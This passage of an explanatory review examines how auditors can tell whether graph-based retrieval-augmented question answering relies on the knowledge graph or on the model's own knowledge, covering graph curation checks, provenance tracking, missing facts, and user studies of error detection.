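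With VAKE, the model writes down the facts it recalls as triples, which an auditor can read. However, a second training stage teaches the model to answer without writing any triples. After this stage, skipping the triples barely changed accuracy on the three benchmarks above and raised average accuracy on four others by about three points for both models. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would therefore have little reason to keep the triples.

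### Ways to expose what the model adds

The simplest check is to ask the question again without the graph, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Ying and colleagues review evidence that direct questions underestimate models' knowledge and that rephrasing a question can change a model's answer. An auditor should therefore try several phrasings and repeat each one. Open questions are better than multiple choice because they leave less room for lucky guesses.

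*Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) uses the term "knowledge leaking" for a model answering from its own knowledge instead of from retrieved evidence, and treats it as a threat to fair evaluation. One of its remedies is a "reject mode", in which the model must decline to answer if the retrieved evidence is insufficient. This should reduce the number of answers that come from memory alone. But if the model decides whether the evidence is sufficient, its own knowledge can still influence that decision.

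Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph-based tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers on MoNaCo, a difficult benchmark based on Wikipedia. That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the correct answers came from the graph.

*Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems that feed the graph to the language model through a learned encoder. A standard encoder repeatedly mixes each entity's information with that of its neighbours, so no simple formula gives one entity's influence on the result. Ex-GraphRAG replaces this encoder with an additive network, which keeps the contributions separate enough to measure. An auditor can then find out which parts of the graph reached the language model, but not what the model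 added from its own weights.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) presents GGA, a detector that examines the model's attention, which is how it weights different parts of its input as it writes. GGA outperforms strong alternatives based on meaning or on the model's confidence. It is designed to find hallucinations, which are fluent statements that contradict the facts or lack support. If a model recalls a correct answer and displays a path that supports it, there is no hallucination to find, yet this case matters most to an auditor checking whether the model relied on the graph. Measuring attention also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial systems rarely have.

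A more ambitious idea is to extract a graph from the model and compare it with the supplied one. Any fact found only in the model's graph might be a hidden influence on its answers. REFLEX and VAKE both produce something like this, but only for one question at a time. VAKE's reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct, so a false triple that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as a true one. Even if a model can write down a fact when asked, that fact may not have influenced an earlier answer. Auditors also can't assume the graph is complete, because the model's weights may contain facts that it didn't write down.

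It may be more practical not to have the model generate the final answer. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a SPARQL query over a graph extracted from text produces the answer. The user can trace the answer back through the query and the matching triples to the exact passages they came from, then edit the query and see how the derivation changes. Parametric knowledge can still affect how the model extracts triples and translates the question into a query, but it can't add a fact after the query has run.

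Accepting only answers from the graph limits the questions a system can answer. *GraphRAGProv* cites figures for KAG, another graph-based system, which answered from its retrieved subgraphs in 33%, 34% and 18% of cases on three multi-hop benchmarks and supplemented the graph with text retrieval when graph reasoning found nothing. An organisation with this rule would have to leave many such questions unanswered or keep adding facts to the graph.

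## What auditors can check in the graph itself

An organisation that adds facts to its graph also has to keep them correct, and auditors can check whether it does without access to the language model. They can read a curated graph, compare two versions of it, trace a statement to its source, and correct the statement if it is wrong. They could do all of this even if the model never used the graph paths it displays.

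### What curation involves

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) blame Wikidata's inconsistent classification partly on its loose editorial policy, which lets anyone edit the content. *WiCleanData* (2026), which presents a cleaned version of the graph, gives the example of the class "film". On 9 May 2026, it was a subclass of "visual work", "audiovisual work", "video work" and "video and/or audio work", among others. A query for all audiovisual works finds the right films only if editors have arranged these classes properly.

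Software can find some errors by testing each triple against rules for its relation. "Currency" should lead to a currency, so (France, currency, Seine) would break a type rule. *WiCleanData* reports about six million such violations in Wikidata, but some of the flagged triples are true. The check flags (Max, notable work, The Mask) because Max is an individual animal, although the triple is correct, since Max is the dog in the film. The check can also miss outdated triples such as (France, currency, French franc), which would pass because the franc is a currency, even though France now uses the euro.

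Other checks look for contradictions. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, use SPARQL queries to find conflicts between classes that can't share members, and to identify what causes each one. For example, this check can catch a mistaken merger of Wikidata's two "Elvis Presley" items, which would produce an item that is both a human being and an album.

Editors also have to attach qualifiers, such as start and end dates. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites an estimate by Santos and colleagues that 0.24% of statements, or more than a million, share their subject and relation with another statement and lack a qualifier that the relation requires. Many of these may be true, but someone needs to check them. A typical case would be France, if the graph listed both the euro and the franc as its currency without dates.

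A reference doesn't always lead to a usable source either. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes an entity, ignores references that record only an import from another Wikimedia project, such as Wikipedia, because they violate Wikidata's referencing policy. It gives equal weight to the number of remaining references and the number of distinct ones, both per statement. An entity with ten statements that all cite the same reference would score 0.55 out of 1. The score is based only on these counts, so an auditor still has to check that each source supports the statement.

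Auditors can rarely check every relationship in a graph by hand. PrimeKG is far smaller than Wikidata, but it still has about four million relationships, and an expert who spent one minute on each would need about 67,500 hours, or roughly 40 working years. Its team relied on existing databases instead, so PrimeKG can inherit their errors as well as their expertise. An auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If 20 of 400 triples are wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. A hospital should sample contraindications separately, since a general sample might include very few of them.

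### Following a triple to its source

Extracted graphs need more checking, but they can have better links to their sources. *GraphMERT* (2025) describes a system that extracts triples from scientific abstracts and links each triple to the passage it came from. In one run, a helper language model completed about 1.76 million candidate triples, and the system discarded nearly 13% of them because the model had hallucinated the object. Filtering by similarity and removing duplicates left 109,293 triples.

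When an answer combines several triples, an auditor needs to know which of them it can do without. The query system in *GraphRAGProv* records this as a polynomial, in which multiplication means that the answer needs both statements and addition means that either will do. Suppose $t_1$ is (Paris, capital of, France), and two different documents both state that France uses the euro, which gives $t_2$ and $t_3$. The record for "euro" is then

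$$t_1 t_2 + t_1 t_3 = t_1(t_2 + t_3)$$

If the extraction software misread the first document, the auditor can delete $t_2$ and the answer still follows from $t_3$. If $t_1$ is wrong, the answer has no remaining support in the graph. The system's demonstration covers 400 cases from two multi-hop benchmarks and reveals extraction and query errors, including in some cases where the final answer is correct.

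### What a missing triple means

All these checks apply to triples that are in the graph. If (France, currency, euro) is missing, either France doesn't use the euro or nobody entered the fact. A missing triple is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. Railway timetables are normally read under the closed-world assumption, so if one lists no train at 3 a.m., passengers can conclude that there isn't one. Wikidata is read under the open-world assumption, so a person with no listed children may still have children.

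Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that a system that accepts only what its graph supports cannot both reject every unsupported falsehood and keep every true fact that the graph lacks. Their example is the question of when the baseball team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. Two facts answer it: (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants) and (San Francisco Giants, most recent World Series win, 2014).

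Suppose the graph contains only the mascot fact, and the model proposes 2014. There are two possible worlds. In $W_1$, the Giants last won in 2014 and nobody recorded it. In $W_2$, they last won in some other year and nobody recorded that. If $O(W)$ is the evidence visible in world $W$, and $T(W, \rho)$ is 1 when the proposed reasoning $\rho$ is true and 0 when it is false, then

$$O(W_1) = O(W_2) = R, \qquad T(W_1, \rho) = 1, \qquad T(W_2, \rho) = 0$$

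The rule's inputs (the question, the evidence $R$ and the proposal $\rho$) are the same in both worlds, so it has to make the same decision in both. It either accepts 2014 in $W_2$, where it is false, or rejects it in $W_1$, where it is true. Better search software can't help, because the missing information isn't there to find. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since a rule that keeps the answer with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $p$ in $W_2$ and $1 - p$ in $W_1$.

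The proof assumes that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the proposal, and that the rule has no other information. Li and Song accept strict rules when someone has certified that the graph is complete for the relevant relation, or when the system can consult an outside source. For example, a hospital that records every drug in its pharmacy can safely treat an unlisted drug as out of stock.

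A strict rule's error rate depends on how complete the graph is, and the theorem doesn't give that rate. Suppose a model makes 100 proposals, 90 of them true, and the graph never supports a false one. If the graph contains 99% of the true facts, the rule rejects about 11 proposals, of which about one is true. If it contains 70%, the rule rejects 37, of which 27 are true. Long paths raise the error rate. If a system retrieves each fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it retrieves all three facts in a three-hop path about 73% of the time.

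Li and Song prefer a softer rule that makes unsupported reasoning less likely without ruling it out. It multiplies the model's probability for each candidate by $e^{-\lambda E}$, where $E$ is a penalty for poor agreement with the graph and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, and then rescales the results. The drawback for auditors is that equal penalties cancel out. If the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.7 and 2012 a probability of 0.3, and the graph supports neither, both can receive the same penalty. The probabilities then stay the same, and the answer depends only on the model's parametric knowledge. The paper's more useful advice for an audit is to label such an answer "unsupported", then search again, verify it elsewhere or decline to answer. Declining is also the right choice on GRACE's broken graphs.

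### What happened when researchers deleted facts

Standard benchmarks largely don't reveal this problem, because their graphs contain the facts needed to answer the questions. To test for it, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues deleted facts from Freebase and reran three systems (*Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, 2025). In one set of tests, they deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. In another, they picked one of the shortest paths from the entity in each question to the correct answer and deleted one triple from it.

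The table shows accuracy on WebQSP, meaning the average share of the correct answers that appeared in the output:

| Method | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One triple on a path deleted | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

Deleting 5% of triples lowered each system's score by at most 1.2 percentage points. Deleting a single well-chosen triple per question lowered Reasoning on Graphs' score by 11 points, over 40% of what it gained from having a graph. On CWQ the losses were smaller, at 2 to 5 points for a deleted step. Every system still scored higher with a damaged graph than with none.

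Some losses were unavoidable because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining facts didn't always imply the deleted one. But the systems also missed paths that were still in the graph. One question was about Justin Bieber's country of birth, and the benchmark's path is (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada). After the researchers deleted that triple, the graph still recorded that he was born in London and that London is in Canada. Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". The remaining path was better evidence than the deleted one, because people can be nationals of a country they weren't born in.

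The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the systems admitted that a fact was missing.

The software that extracts a graph may also split one entity into several. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) shows a graph of an article on butterflies with separate entries for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". A search that reaches one entry may never find facts attached to another. Merging them would also be risky, because a fact about females, such as that they lay eggs, could then be applied to all butterflies. The paper's system adds temporary links between similar entries during a search, and a language model uses what it learned in training to decide which to follow. This can recover missing connections, but an auditor won't find the temporary links in the stored graph.

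### What a schema leaves out

Some facts are missing because the graph has no way to express them. FoodAtlas, a graph that software extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers, links foods to the chemicals they contain, and chemicals to diseases through positive or negative correlation. It has no direct link between a food and a disease. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a question-answering system built on this graph might turn "Is there evidence that honey helps with cough?" into "Which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough?" The second question is about correlation, so it excludes trials in which patients simply ate honey. This exclusion results from the choice of relations, which was made before any facts were entered.

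Li and Song call such a claim "out of schema" and distinguish it from one that is merely unsupported. The distinction matters for repairs because an editor can add a missing triple in a minute, but adding a new relation requires a decision about the whole graph.

A triple can also omit the conditions that made it true. One of the researchers who tried the system from Lee and colleagues noticed a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The researcher found the mistake only by opening the source, which described an experiment in which scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries. The claim was true of those berries, but the triple (blueberry, contains, curcumin) appears to describe blueberries in general. A path could then run from blueberries through curcumin to a lower risk of heart disease. The resulting dietary advice would be unfounded even though every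 step was in the graph and came from a genuine paper.

Two participants also complained that the graph omitted doses and concentrations. A chemical may be harmful in large amounts and harmless in the traces found in food, but the relation "contains" doesn't distinguish between them. Exceptions can be lost just as easily. If a guideline rules out a drug in pregnancy except for women with a mechanical heart valve, the triple (drug, contraindicated in, pregnancy) summarizes the rule fairly but is wrong for those women.

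Graphs can store some of this context in qualifiers, and some attach a confidence score to each triple. This context helps only if someone enters it and the system passes it on with the triple. Li and Song point out that a reliability score isn't a probability unless someone has calibrated it. Lee and colleagues chose not to display an overall certainty score, partly because a close match between two names doesn't show that the match is correct.

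### Whether people catch more errors

Even if a graph is easy to inspect in principle, people may not inspect it well. As of October 2026, no published controlled study appears to have compared how many errors people catch when checking answers with and without a curated knowledge graph. Raman and colleagues had people rate paths for readability and usefulness, but those ratings don't show whether people could spot a wrong answer. Several recent studies cover parts of the question.

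The best evidence that a graph display helps comes from school mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people each check ten worked solutions in one of four formats. Participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step.

| Format | Errors detected | Average time per solution |
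|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph did best, scoring 12 points above ordinary text, but interactive text alone accounted for 7 of those points. The nodes in these graphs are quantities and results within a calculation, not facts about the world. A reader can find an arithmetic mistake from the page alone, but would need another source to check whether a triple saying that France uses the franc is still true. Errors were also unusually common, appearing in 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool, and people may be less alert when most answers are right.

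Studies of real knowledge graphs are smaller and less encouraging. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ. In this system, a language model writes a SPARQL query, and the screen shows the query, a diagram of its structure and the results. The researchers warned everyone that the system made mistakes, demonstrated one, and included questions it tended to get wrong. Four of the 14 still accepted answers without trying to check them.

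Participants' favorite part of the display was a diagram of the system's current stage, which the researchers think was probably the biggest cause of misplaced trust. People who knew little about knowledge graphs almost never read a query before running it. Experts did, but they tended to believe the answer if the query's structure looked sensible, and one was certain of the answer before the query had run. When LinkQ wrongly returned no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, a participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none. This is the closed-world mistake of taking a missing result to mean that there is nothing to find. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have trusted a plain chatbot more or less.

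Lee and colleagues saw similar habits in five students who used a chat window beside tables of triples. The researchers had planted errors, such as reversing the meaning of positive and negative correlation. Participants usually read the answer first, then searched the tables for words that matched it. One relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe".

The researchers then built an interface that shows a summary of the evidence before the answer, and tried it with six people experienced in food science. One of them noticed that the system had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", corrected the match and got better results. The same person also found the injected blueberries. In both cases, they knew enough about the subject to suspect an error. Lee and colleagues point out that users can't notice a missing fact if the system didn't retrieve it and they didn't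 already know it. The researchers didn't measure time or the share of errors caught.

Showing evidence may also lower people's trust in a model without much changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that uses text instead of a graph to match the claims in an answer to evidence in scientific papers. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that learning the new interface took up time people could have spent correcting their work.

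*HypoChainer* (2025) reports another small experiment, in which 12 graduate students had 90 minutes to find existing drugs that might treat haemophilia B. Four of the six who used its graph-based tool succeeded, compared with two of the six who used a simpler system. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance, and the task was to find good candidates, not to detect bad answers.

Lee and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison with planted errors as the next step. A hospital could run a small version before relying on such a system. It could give some pharmacists answers with the supporting triples and give others the same answers alone. The planted errors could include false triples, missing facts, and true triples without their context. The hospital would then measure how many errors each group caught, how many correct answers each group rejected, and how long the work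 took.
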